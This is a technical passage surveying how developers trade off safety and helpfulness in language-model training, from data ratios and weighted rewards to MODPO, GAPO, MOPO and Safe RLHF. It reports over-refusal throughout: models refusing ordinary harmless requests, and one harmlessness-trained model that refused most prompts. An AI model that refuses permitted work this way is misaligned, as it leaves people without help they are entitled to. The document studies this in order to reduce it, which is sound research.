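Most developers of large models don't publish their prompt ratios, but Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, gives them in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection trained a separate version of the 501-billion-parameter Beam for safety and general alignment, using 1.6% safety data in SFT. In reinforcement learning, safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5%, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Harmless safety tasks therefore made up about 0.8% of the reinforcement learning mix.

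Reflection then used on-policy distillation to combine this version with one trained mainly for coding and other agentic tasks. In this last step, a model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialised versions assign to them. The report gives the changes at each stage as relative percentages, and working backwards from the released model's scores gives approximate rates for the earlier stages.

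| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 86% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| After distillation (released model) | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on harmful requests by 7 points and lowered its score on harmless ones by 9. Distillation then reversed most of both changes. Reflection saw the same pattern in earlier versions of the model. The five-to-one ratio may have caused the loss on harmless requests, but Reflection reports no runs at other ratios, so the judge or the difficulty of the tasks could also be the cause. A developer who measured over-refusal only before distillation would have overestimated it in the finished model.

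Model size also mattered. With the same data and training recipe, increasing the safety version from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 49% in relative terms, while its score on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. A ratio that makes a small trial model refuse too much may therefore suit a larger one.

A published ratio may also differ from the ratio that affects training. Several common methods sample a group of answers to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the prompt has no effect. For this reason, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and dropped the prompts for which all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe. Reflection also dropped tasks that its model already handled reliably after SFT.

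Suppose a model answers each harmless prompt 95% of the time and refuses each harmful one 70% of the time, and a judge marks every answer as a pass or a fail. With eight answers per prompt, only 34% of the harmless prompts would get both passes and fails, compared with 94% of the harmful ones. An even ratio would then act like a ratio of almost three to one in favour of harmful prompts. The imbalance partly corrects itself, because more harmless prompts get mixed marks once the model starts to over-refuse. Developers can track the imbalance by counting the prompts of each kind that get mixed marks.

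### Training on safety and helpfulness in sequence

Some developers train on one goal and then the other instead of mixing the data. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested both orders with DPO on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models worked as agents, taking actions with simulated tools. Most of the 144 tasks were legitimate but risky if done carelessly. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication but doesn't give the new dose. A safe agent checks the records or asks the user instead of guessing.

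Language models graded each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Before training, all four models scored poorly on safety, between 0.9 and 1.7 depending on the model and the grader, because they tended to act at the first opportunity. Plaut trained each model on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, using a different grader from the one that scored its training attempts.

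To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model. Write $S$ for the safety score after safety training alone, $H$ for the safety score after helpfulness training alone, and $SH$ for the safety score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The share that persisted is

$$\frac{SH - H}{S - H}.$$

If these scores were 2.2, 1.2 and 2.04, the share would be 84%, which was the average Plaut found at each of two strengths of the KL penalty. Individual models ranged from 64% to slightly above 100%. When safety training came second instead, an average of only 11% of the gain in helpfulness remained with the weaker penalty, and 4% with the stronger one.

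A developer using a similar setup therefore shouldn't count on later helpfulness training to undo excessive caution. The asymmetry may not hold in other setups. When Bhandari and colleagues trained a chat model on one goal and then the other, it lost part of what it had learned first. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, in which case the model would have stayed safe because the training had changed little.

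Across all the training runs, gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on both goals at once only produced another point near that line, even though the training data included attempts that scored well on both. An agent can earn full marks on both, for instance, by gathering the missing information before acting.

One likely reason is a lack of data. Plaut trained on pairs of attempts at the same task, with 2,000 to 3,600 pairs for the combined goal and 10,000 to 13,400 for each single goal. Training for three passes instead of one made up for only part of the difference.

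The way Plaut selected the pairs may have mattered more. For the combined goal, Plaut included a pair only if the better attempt's average of the safety and helpfulness scores was at least 2 points higher than the other's. A perfect attempt averages 3. Refusing the task outright typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5, and completing it unsafely averages 1.5 to 2, so pairs comparing either one with a perfect attempt were left out. The combined data therefore trained the models to avoid attempts that were poor on both counts, but rarely to prefer a safe and helpful attempt over a refusal or an unsafe completion. Lowering the required gap to 1 point would include those comparisons and better test whether DPO can improve both goals together.

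## Weighting two rewards and estimating the range of trade-offs

Plaut's combined training goal weighted safety and helpfulness equally. A developer who scores the two separately can choose other weights, or train several models with different weights to see how much helpfulness they lose for each gain in harmlessness. Reinforcement learning runs take a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to approximate the same range of models with less.

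### The weighted reward and its solution

Scalarization is the general name for combining several scores into one, here with a weighted sum. Write $r$ for the helpfulness reward of an answer, $c$ for its harm cost and $\lambda$ for the weight on harm. With a KL penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

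This is the usual RLHF objective with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward, so its best solution has the form that DPO relies on:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Each extra point of harm cost makes an answer less likely by a factor of $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. With $\lambda=2$ and $\beta=1$ the factor is 7.4, and with $\beta=0.1$ it is almost 500 million.

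Suppose a starting model is equally likely to refuse a request ($r=0$, $c=0$), help in part ($r=1$, $c=0.2$) or help in full ($r=2$, $c=1$). With $\beta=1$, the formula gives these models:

| Model | Refuse | Partial help | Full help | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| $\lambda=0$ | 9% | 24% | 67% | 1.58 | 0.71 |
| $\lambda=2$ | 26% | 48% | 26% | 1.00 | 0.36 |
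| $\lambda=4$ | 42% | 52% | 6% | 0.63 | 0.16 |

With cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, the three trained models lie on a rising curve, at (0.16, 0.63), (0.36, 1.00) and (0.71, 1.58). The curve flattens slightly to the right, so each further unit of harm adds a little less helpfulness. The starting model lies below the curve, because the model with $\lambda=2$ has the same reward at a lower cost.

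A model that always gave partial help would do better still, with a reward of 1 and a cost of only 0.2. The KL penalty keeps training from reaching it, since it is much further from the starting model (a divergence of 1.10, compared with 0.04 for $\lambda=2$). The three trained models are therefore on the front only in the sense that no model that stays as close to the starting model gets more reward without more harm. If the developer lowers $\beta$ to 0.1 and keeps $\lambda=2$, the model gives partial help 99.5% of the time.

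Many papers use the weighted reward $w\,r - (1-w)\,c$ instead. This corresponds to $\lambda=(1-w)/w$, but it also changes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the helpfulness reward from $\beta$ to $\beta/w$. For example, $w=0.2$ gives $\lambda=4$ and makes the penalty five times as strong. The effect of a weight also depends on the units of the scores, since doubling every harm cost has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. A published weight is therefore of little use to another developer without the reward models and the value of $\beta$.

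### When some weight reaches every point

If training could produce any set of answer probabilities, then for any two models there would be a third whose probabilities are the average of theirs. Its expected reward and cost would be halfway between theirs, because both are linear in the probabilities. Its KL divergence would be at most the average of theirs, because the divergence is convex. The achievable combinations of cost and KL-penalised reward therefore form a region without dents, and a straight line can touch its edge at any point without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weight $\lambda$ that makes the point optimal, so each point on the front between cost and KL-penalised reward can be reached with some $\lambda$.

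Without the KL penalty, the best model can change abruptly as the weight $\lambda$ changes. In the three-answer example, it always helps in full when $\lambda$ is below 1.25, always helps in part between 1.25 and 5, and always refuses above 5. Mixtures of these answers are optimal only at exactly 1.25 or 5, where two answers tie. With a weak penalty, the change is nearly as abrupt. As $\lambda$ goes from 1 to 1.5, the share of full answers falls from 46% to 35% with $\beta=1$, but from 88% to 12% with $\beta=0.1$. If neighbouring weights give very different models, a developer should try a weight between them or a larger $\beta$.

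Real models can't produce every set of probabilities, and training may stop before it reaches the best one. Suppose a limited model must treat every prompt alike, and that partial help has a reward of 0.8 and a cost of 0.5. Partial help is then on the front, since neither refusing nor full help beats it on both measures. But it scores higher than refusing only if $\lambda$ is below 1.6, and higher than full help only if $\lambda$ is above 2.4, so no weight selects it. Maximising reward with cost limited to 0.5 would select it.

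That gap closes if the model can vary its answers. Refusing half the time and helping in full the other half gives a reward of 1 at the same cost of 0.5, so partial help is no longer on the front. The toy case doesn't show how often large language models run into such gaps, which is an empirical question.

### Hypervolume

Researchers often compare two methods of estimating a front by giving each front a single score, its hypervolume. With two goals, this is the area of the results that at least one model on the front equals or beats, bounded by a chosen reference point. For the three trained models above, with a reference point of zero reward and a cost of 1, the area is 0.93, or 0.80 without the middle model.

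The reference point affects how much extreme models contribute to the area. The model with $\lambda=0$ adds 0.16 when the reference cost is 1, but 0.74 when it is 2. Hypervolume can also increase when a method produces more models, since each new one can fill a gap, and it increases with improvements in parts of the front that a developer would never use. A fair comparison between two methods requires the same number of models and the same reference point, and the developer still has to look at the models near the intended balance.

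### What each method needs

Suppose a developer wants six models, each with a different balance of two goals. The methods differ in how many training runs and what data they need.

| Method | How it sets the balance | Training runs | Data besides prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted RLHF | Weights the rewards | 6 | A reward model for each goal |
| MODPO | Weights the rewards inside a DPO loss | 6 | Comparisons for one goal, a reward model for the other |
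| Rewarded soups | Averages the parameters of single-goal models | 2 | A reward model for each goal |
| Rewards-in-Context | States the desired scores in the prompt | 1, in stages | A reward model for each goal and a set of example answers |
| P-GAPO | Weights gradients of equal length | 6 | A reward model for each goal |
| GAPO and PAMA | Adjust the weights during training | 1, for one balance only | A reward model for each goal |

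The counts leave out the cost of training the reward models, which a developer can reuse for every balance.

### MODPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extend DPO to a weighted reward, a method they call multi-objective direct preference optimization, or MODPO. Let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on harmlessness, and write $\Delta$ for the difference between the preferred answer and the other one. As in DPO, $g_\theta$ is the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training. For the best model, the weighted reward difference equals $\beta\,\Delta g_\theta$, and solving for helpfulness gives

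$$\Delta r_{\text{helpful}} = \frac{\beta}{w}\,\Delta g_\theta - \frac{1-w}{w}\,\Delta r_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Putting this difference into the standard reward-model loss gives a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w}\,\Delta g_\theta - \frac{1-w}{w}\,\Delta r_{\text{harmless}}\Big)\Big].$$

The comparisons are only about helpfulness. The last term, the margin, accounts for harmlessness. It comes from a reward model that the developer trains once beforehand.

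The margin can reverse a preference. Suppose $w=0.5$ and $\beta=0.5$, and the more helpful answer leads by 1 point on helpfulness but trails by 2 on harmlessness. The expression in the loss becomes $\Delta g_\theta + 2$. Training pushes it towards the true helpfulness difference of 1, so $\Delta g_\theta$ approaches −1. The odds of the model giving the safer answer rather than the more helpful one rise to about 2.7 times those of the starting model, even though people judged the other answer more helpful.

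Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of answers from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness for each pair. They trained models at six weights from 0 to 1. Each model took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with weighted RLHF, so all six would take about 24 GPU-hours with MODPO and 83 with weighted RLHF.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues treated two existing reward models as the truth and used them to relabel all the pairs. MODPO's front was at least as good as weighted RLHF's at both strengths of the KL penalty. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness, while weighted RLHF was slightly better on harmlessness. They suggest that harmlessness is easy to learn through reinforcement learning because a model can achieve it by refusing. They also trained on the original human judgements and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the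 starting model. MODPO again gave the better front.

All the prompts in these experiments came from attempts to provoke harmful answers, so the results don't measure needless refusals of ordinary requests. The team also tested each model every tenth of a pass through the data and plotted only the results that were on a front. Because the measurements are noisy, keeping only the best ones makes any method look better than a typical run of it.

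### Weighting losses is not weighting rewards

MODPO also beat a simpler method that trains on both sets of comparisons with DPO, using loss weights of $w$ and $1-w$. This result is relevant to developers who set the balance through the data mix, because loss weights and data shares have the same average effect. Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to MODPO learning one goal at a time instead of learning from two noisy sets at once.

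Another likely reason is that comparisons don't record how much worse an answer is. For a single pair, training with loss weights brings the model's preference to the weighted average of the two preference probabilities. In the same pair, the first answer leads by 1 on helpfulness and trails by 2 on harmlessness, so people would prefer it 73% of the time for helpfulness and 12% of the time for harmlessness. With equal weights, the average is 42.5%, which corresponds to a score difference of −0.30, while the weighted reward gives −0.50.

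If the harmlessness deficit grows from 2 to 10, the weighted reward difference falls to −4.5. With loss weights, the difference falls only to −0.55, because the harmlessness preference can't go below 0%. Loss weights therefore penalize an extremely dangerous answer about as much as a moderately bad one. Weighted rewards penalize the dangerous answer more, provided the reward model scores severity correctly.

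### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one model for each reward from the same starting point and then average the models' parameters:

$$\theta = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{helpful}} + a\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The developer can try many values of $a$ without further training and choose among them using a set of test prompts. Each resulting model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary model.

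Averaging two models' parameters need not average their behaviour, because neural networks aren't linear. The method works if the averaged model's score on each reward is at least the average of the two original models' scores, using the same weights. To match weighted RLHF, the averaged models also have to lie on the front. Rame and colleagues prove that both conditions hold approximately in a simplified case where the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters and these functions have compatible shapes. They argue that this case is a reasonable description when the fine-tuned models remain close together, which is more likely if they start from the same pretrained model.

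They tested the method on LLaMA 7B with reinforcement learning and low-rank updates. In two summarisation tasks, one reward model scored completeness and another scored factual accuracy. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a lower score is better. Soups scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for weighted RLHF, so two runs nearly matched a much larger set. The reward models in their assistant experiments all scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built, so those experiments provide little evidence about trading helpfulness against harm.

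Soups do worse when the goals conflict more sharply. When Zhou and colleagues averaged two DPO models, one for each goal, the fronts were worse than MODPO's at both strengths of the KL penalty. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) averaged two models trained with reinforcement learning, and every part of the resulting front was worse than the fronts from weighted RLHF and their own method. Their harmlessness model refused most prompts, while only 39% of the helpfulness model's answers were harmless. Models this different may not average well. Soups can still give a developer a first look at the range with little compute, but other methods may produce better fronts.

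### Rewards-in-Context

One model can also cover the whole range of trade-offs if its prompt includes the scores that its answer should receive. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) train such a model with SFT alone. They score every example answer with each reward model and rescale each reward model's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then write the scores into the prompt, to one decimal place, and train the model to produce the answer. Bad answers are useful too, because they teach the model what low-scoring answers look like.

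The original data contains few answers that score well on both goals, so in a second stage the model writes new answers to prompts that specify the highest score on every goal but one and a random score on the remaining goal. The reward models score these answers. Yang and colleagues discard an answer if all its scores are below set thresholds, such as the 70th percentile. They continue SFT on the rest, together with original examples that pass the same filter.

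After training, the developer has to convert each goal's weight into a target score. In the version chosen for its simplicity, a goal with a weight of at least one half gets the highest possible target, and a goal with a smaller weight gets a lower one. If scores run from −3 to 3 and helpfulness has a weight of 0.2, the prompt specifies a harmlessness score of 3 and a helpfulness score of −0.6. With equal weights, both targets are 3.

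On a helpful-assistant task, the method had a better plotted trade-off front between the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards than soups and weighted RLHF. It took about 10% of the GPU time of weighted RLHF. The saving is largest for a developer who wants many balances between the two rewards, since each weighted run produces only one.

This flexibility creates a safety risk because the model has learned to write less harmless answers when the prompt specifies a low harmlessness score. In a deployed product, developers must therefore set the score themselves and prevent users from changing it. A developer who wants only one fixed balance can avoid the problem by using the model's best answers to train another model that doesn't take scores.

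### Adjusting the weights during training

Fixed weights can work badly when one reward is much easier to improve than the other. Gradient methods instead update the weights at each step. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes a weighted average of the rewards' gradients, using the weights that make the average as short as possible. A small step in that direction improves every reward unless the average is zero. In that case, training has reached a Pareto stationary point, where no small step can improve them all.

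MGDA improves all goals by equal amounts, so it gives more weight to the goal with the shorter gradient. Suppose the helpfulness gradient has length 4, the harmlessness gradient has length 1, and the two are at right angles. MGDA then gives helpfulness a weight of 1/17. Li and colleagues argue that this weighting slows progress on the goal that still has the most room for improvement.

GAPO divides each gradient by a power $p$ of its own length before choosing the weights. With $p=1$, both gradients in the example have length 1 and get equal weight, so helpfulness improves four times as fast as harmlessness. With $p=2$, it improves 16 times as fast as harmlessness. To save memory, GAPO uses only the gradients of the model's last layer to set the direction.

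They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 83,400 comparisons. One baseline was Safe RLHF, which trains under a limit on harm. The table gives average scores from the two reward models on about 8,200 test prompts.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness alone | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
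| Harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA and Safe RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness. But about 16% of the safer version's answers were harmful by this measure, which many developers would find unacceptable. GAPO sets the balance between the two goals automatically, so a developer who wants fewer harmful answers needs the variant P-GAPO, which applies fixed weights to gradients of equal length.

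Li and colleagues trained P-GAPO at four helpfulness weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8). It mostly did better than weighted RLHF at 0.4 and 0.6 and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. However, the same weight doesn't necessarily give the same balance in both methods, because P-GAPO ignores the scale of the rewards and weighted RLHF does not. Each front had only four models, so training weighted RLHF at a few more weights might have filled the gap in the middle.

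*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, a method that chooses the weights with less computation. Comparing full gradients is slow for a model with billions of parameters, so PAMA uses advantages, which are single numbers that measure how much better an answer scored than expected. It sets negative advantages to zero and then finds the weighted average closest to zero, which is the smallest of the resulting values.

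If the developer applies this rule to each answer separately, an answer that beats expectations by 3 points on one goal and 1 point on the other scores 1. An answer that beats expectations on only one goal scores 0. A needless refusal would earn nothing for being harmless, since it is unhelpful. But a justified refusal might also earn nothing, unless the helpfulness reward model scores it well.

PAMA has no result for helpfulness and harmlessness together. The closest test trained Llama 2 7B to give answers that were both harmless and long. Both rewards rose more steadily with PAMA than with weighted RLHF or a form of MGDA that needs less computation. Weighted RLHF ended lower on harmlessness, and the MGDA variant fluctuated widely. However, long answers are not necessarily helpful. The two goals may also have hardly conflicted, because a model can lengthen a harmless answer without making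 it more dangerous.

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point under certain assumptions. Even a model that refused everything could be at such a point, because any change would make it less harmless.

### Whether common methods miss the front

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* that weighted rewards, MODPO, soups and Rewards-in-Context consistently fail to reach the Pareto front because each relies on a single combined reward. Their method, MOPO, maximises people's preference for the model's answers on one goal while keeping preference on the other goals above set minimums.

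Part of their evidence comes from toy problems in which the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1. They trained small models with DPO on comparisons for one reward, on comparisons where both rewards agreed, and on comparisons from a weighted reward. All of these models missed large parts of the front, while maximizing the first reward with a minimum set on the second came close to it. The comparison is uneven because any one weight should give only one balance, and because the constrained solution used the true reward functions while DPO had to learn from sampled comparisons.

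The first pair of rewards is $e^x+\sqrt{y}-y$ and $-\sin x - y^2$. The model controls only $y$, and the Pareto front runs from $y=0$ to $y=0.25$, where the first reward peaks. The front is concave, so a weighted sum can reach every point on it. Equal weights, for example, give a $y$ of about 0.15.

The second pair is $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$. Any weighted sum of these is highest at $y=0$ or $y=1$, so weighting misses every answer in between. But those answers are not on the front if the model can vary its choice. When $x=0$, always choosing $y=0.5$ gives rewards of 0.25 and −0.41. Choosing $y=1$ 58.5% of the time and $y=0$ otherwise gives average rewards of 0.585 and −0.41. The middle answer is better only for a developer who needs a limit on each answer rather than on the average.

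Their mathematical proof is narrower than the criticism. It shows that averaging the parameters of single-goal models can fail to produce the best model for a weighted reward. This is a real objection to soups, but it uses the weighted-reward solution as the standard. The paper lists MODPO and Rewards-in-Context among the methods the proof covers, though neither averages the parameters of separate models.

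MOPO's own solution also has the form of a weighted sum. Apart from a constant, the probability of an answer relative to the starting model is

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y)+\lambda\, q(y)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the chances that people prefer the answer on the main goal and on the other goal, and $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Training raises $\lambda$ while the second goal is below its minimum and lowers it otherwise. A developer who knew the final $\lambda$ could get the same ideal solution by fixing it from the start. The practical advantage is that the developer can state a minimum instead of guessing a weight.

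MOPO did well on real models. Agnihotri and colleagues trained five models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons and scored them with public reward models. On Llama 3.1 8B, MOPO scored 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.46 for harmlessness, compared with 0.41 and 0.47 for Rewards-in-Context and 0.32 and 0.33 for MODPO. MOPO's 0.07 lead in helpfulness over Rewards-in-Context is about three standard errors across five runs, while the difference in harmlessness could easily be due to chance. On a Mistral model, MOPO scored 0.45 and 0.47, compared with 0.48 and 0.47 for PARM, which uses one reward model that takes the desired weights as input. These scores support MOPO as a practical method, but they do not show that weighted rewards can't reach the Pareto front.

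### Judging with the training reward

Many of these comparisons use the same reward models for training and testing. Training favours answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates, so testing with the same model counts its errors as improvements. For example, if true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better than average. A second reward model with independent errors would, on average, show that gain of 2 points.

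GAPO shows that the choice of judge can matter. The reward models used in training scored its two versions, $p=1$ and $p=2$, similarly, with $p=2$ slightly ahead on helpfulness. When GPT-4o compared their answers to 129 ordinary and 83 harmful prompts, $p=1$ was clearly better. The prompt sets are small, but a developer who relied on the reward models could easily have chosen $p=2$.

Zhou and colleagues' relabelling experiment avoids part of the problem. They trained their models only on comparisons labelled by the two "true" reward models, and used the same reward models' scores in the test. This measures how well a method finds a known front. It doesn't show that the scores match what people want, so the second experiment with human judgements was also necessary.

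Average rewards can also hide over-refusal. The model that Li and colleagues trained on harmlessness alone refused most prompts, yet its two scores averaged 2.92, higher than the starting model's 2.06. Models on the final front therefore need separate tests for harmful answers and over-refusal.

### Predicting a ratio from small runs

A developer might try to predict the best ratio or weight from a few runs instead of scanning every one. One way is to fit a curve, for example one where harmful answers fall exponentially towards a minimum as safety data increases. With few runs, the prediction can be badly wrong. In the earlier scan of Llama 3.1 8B, 600, 800 and 1,000 safety examples led to 55, 37 and 20 harmful answers out of 2,000. An exponential curve through these points predicts about 4 harmful answers at 1,200 examples and fewer than zero at 1,400. The actual numbers were 17 and 16.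 The first three counts have standard errors of 4 to 7 answers, which is enough to hide where the curve flattens.

Meta and Reflection both found that the effect of a mix changed with model size, so results from small models may not hold for large ones. Small runs are safer for ruling out mixes that do badly on both goals than for choosing the final percentage.

We can use the formula for the best model to predict the effect of a new reward weight without further training. To go from a weight of $\lambda$ to $\lambda'$, we multiply the probability of each answer by $\exp(-(\lambda'-\lambda)\,c/\beta)$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. In the three-answer example, going from $\lambda=2$ to $\lambda=4$ multiplies the probability of partial help by 0.67 and of full help by 0.14. After rescaling, the probabilities are 42%, 52% and 6%, as in the table.

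A developer could sample many answers to each prompt from one trained model, have graders mark harmful answers and needless refusals, and reweight the marks to estimate both rates at a nearby $\lambda$. The estimate is exact only if training reached the best solution, and the method works only for small changes in $\lambda$. With $\beta=0.1$, raising $\lambda$ by 0.1 makes an answer with a cost of 1 less likely by a factor of 2.7, but raising it by 1 makes that answer less likely by a factor of 22,000, so the estimate would depend on only a few of the sampled answers. For small changes, the method can help a developer choose the weight for the next full run.

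## Maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

A reward weight is hard to choose in advance because its effect depends on the scale of both scores and on the KL penalty. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example from a simulated task in which an agent must reach a goal while avoiding lava. When training used a weighted sum of the rewards, even the smallest penalty weight tested, 0.01, almost eliminated visits to the lava. A developer can instead set a limit on harm and let training find the weight.

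### From a limit to a weight

As before, $r$ is the helpfulness reward and $c$ the harm cost. Write $d$ for the highest average cost the developer will accept. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

The standard way to solve it is to subtract a penalty for exceeding the limit, which gives the Lagrangian:

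$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Suppose an opponent picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the model exceeds the limit, the opponent can make $L$ as low as they like by choosing a large enough $\lambda$. If the model stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda=0$, which leaves the original objective. The model with the highest $L$ against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem. For any fixed $\lambda$, $\lambda d$ is constant, so the best model maximises the weighted reward $r-\lambda c$.

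The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $d-\mathbb{E}[c]$. Moving $\lambda$ downhill gives the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\hat{C}-d)\big),$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the average cost measured on recent answers and $\alpha$ is a step size. The weight on harm rises while the model is over the limit and falls while it is under. It can't go below zero, where it would reward harm.

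In the three-answer example, with $\beta=1$, a limit of 0.25 and $\alpha=5$, the updates run as follows if the model reaches its best solution each time.

| Updates so far | $\lambda$ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.714 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 0.273 |
| 3 | 2.74 | 0.260 |
| 4 | 2.79 | 0.254 |

The weight settles at about 2.83. The model then refuses 34% of the time, helps partly 52% of the time and helps fully 15% of the time, for an average reward of 0.81. As with MOPO, fixing this weight from the start would have given the same model.

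Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe the final $\lambda$ as a shadow price for harmfulness. In the example, relaxing the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 would raise the KL-penalised reward by about 0.028. They also prove that the best model's average harmfulness never rises as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search can find the right $\lambda$.

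Some limits give no useful value of the weight $\lambda$. Any limit above 0.714 leaves $\lambda$ at zero, because the model already meets it without a penalty. A limit of 0 would make $\lambda$ grow without bound, because only a model that always refuses could meet it. Proofs about these methods usually rule out the second case by assuming Slater's condition, which requires that some model stays strictly below the limit.

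### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) first applied this approach to language models trained on human feedback. Crowdworkers labelled each answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A full answer to a murderer's question could therefore rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of harmlessness judgements, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference.

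A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings and a cost model from the harmlessness rankings. An ordinary reward-model loss fixes only the differences between scores, so a limit of 0 would have no meaning. Dai and colleagues fixed the zero point with the safety labels. With $y_a$ for the more harmful answer, $y_b$ for the other, and $s$ equal to 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, the cost model's loss is

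$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_a)-c(x,y_b)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_a\,c(x,y_a)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_b\,c(x,y_b)\big)\big].$$

The last two terms push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

"Safe RLHF" started from Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on the Alpaca instructions, and trained it in three rounds. In each round, the researchers collected answers from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning. From the second round, they also added prompts written by researchers to expose the model's weaknesses. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. They updated the logarithm of $\lambda$, the weight on cost, to keep $\lambda$ positive, and measured the cost as a moving average.

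Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo score was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points. Both gains were large, but Alpaca had received no training on human preferences and had a lot of room to improve. The test prompts came largely from safety datasets and attempts to provoke harm, so the results don't measure over-refusal of ordinary requests. In GAPO's later comparison, which used a different model, about 32% of answers were still harmful after Safe RLHF.

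Dai and colleagues also compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on harm: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with Alpaca's. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but made the other worse. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as Safe RLHF.

This result is puzzling because, in theory, some fixed weight should match the constrained solution. The best weight may have been between those tested, for instance between 2 and 5. Training may also never have reached the ideal solution, so that a weight that changed during training led to a better model. The two methods also differed in how they treated the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Safe RLHF divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$ but keeps the KL term at a constant strength, so a higher $\lambda$ also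 strengthens the penalty relative to the helpfulness reward. The fixed-weight reward is not divided in this way. The comparison therefore shows that Safe RLHF worked better than a coarse scan of weights, but it doesn't show that a limit is better than a weight.

### The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset

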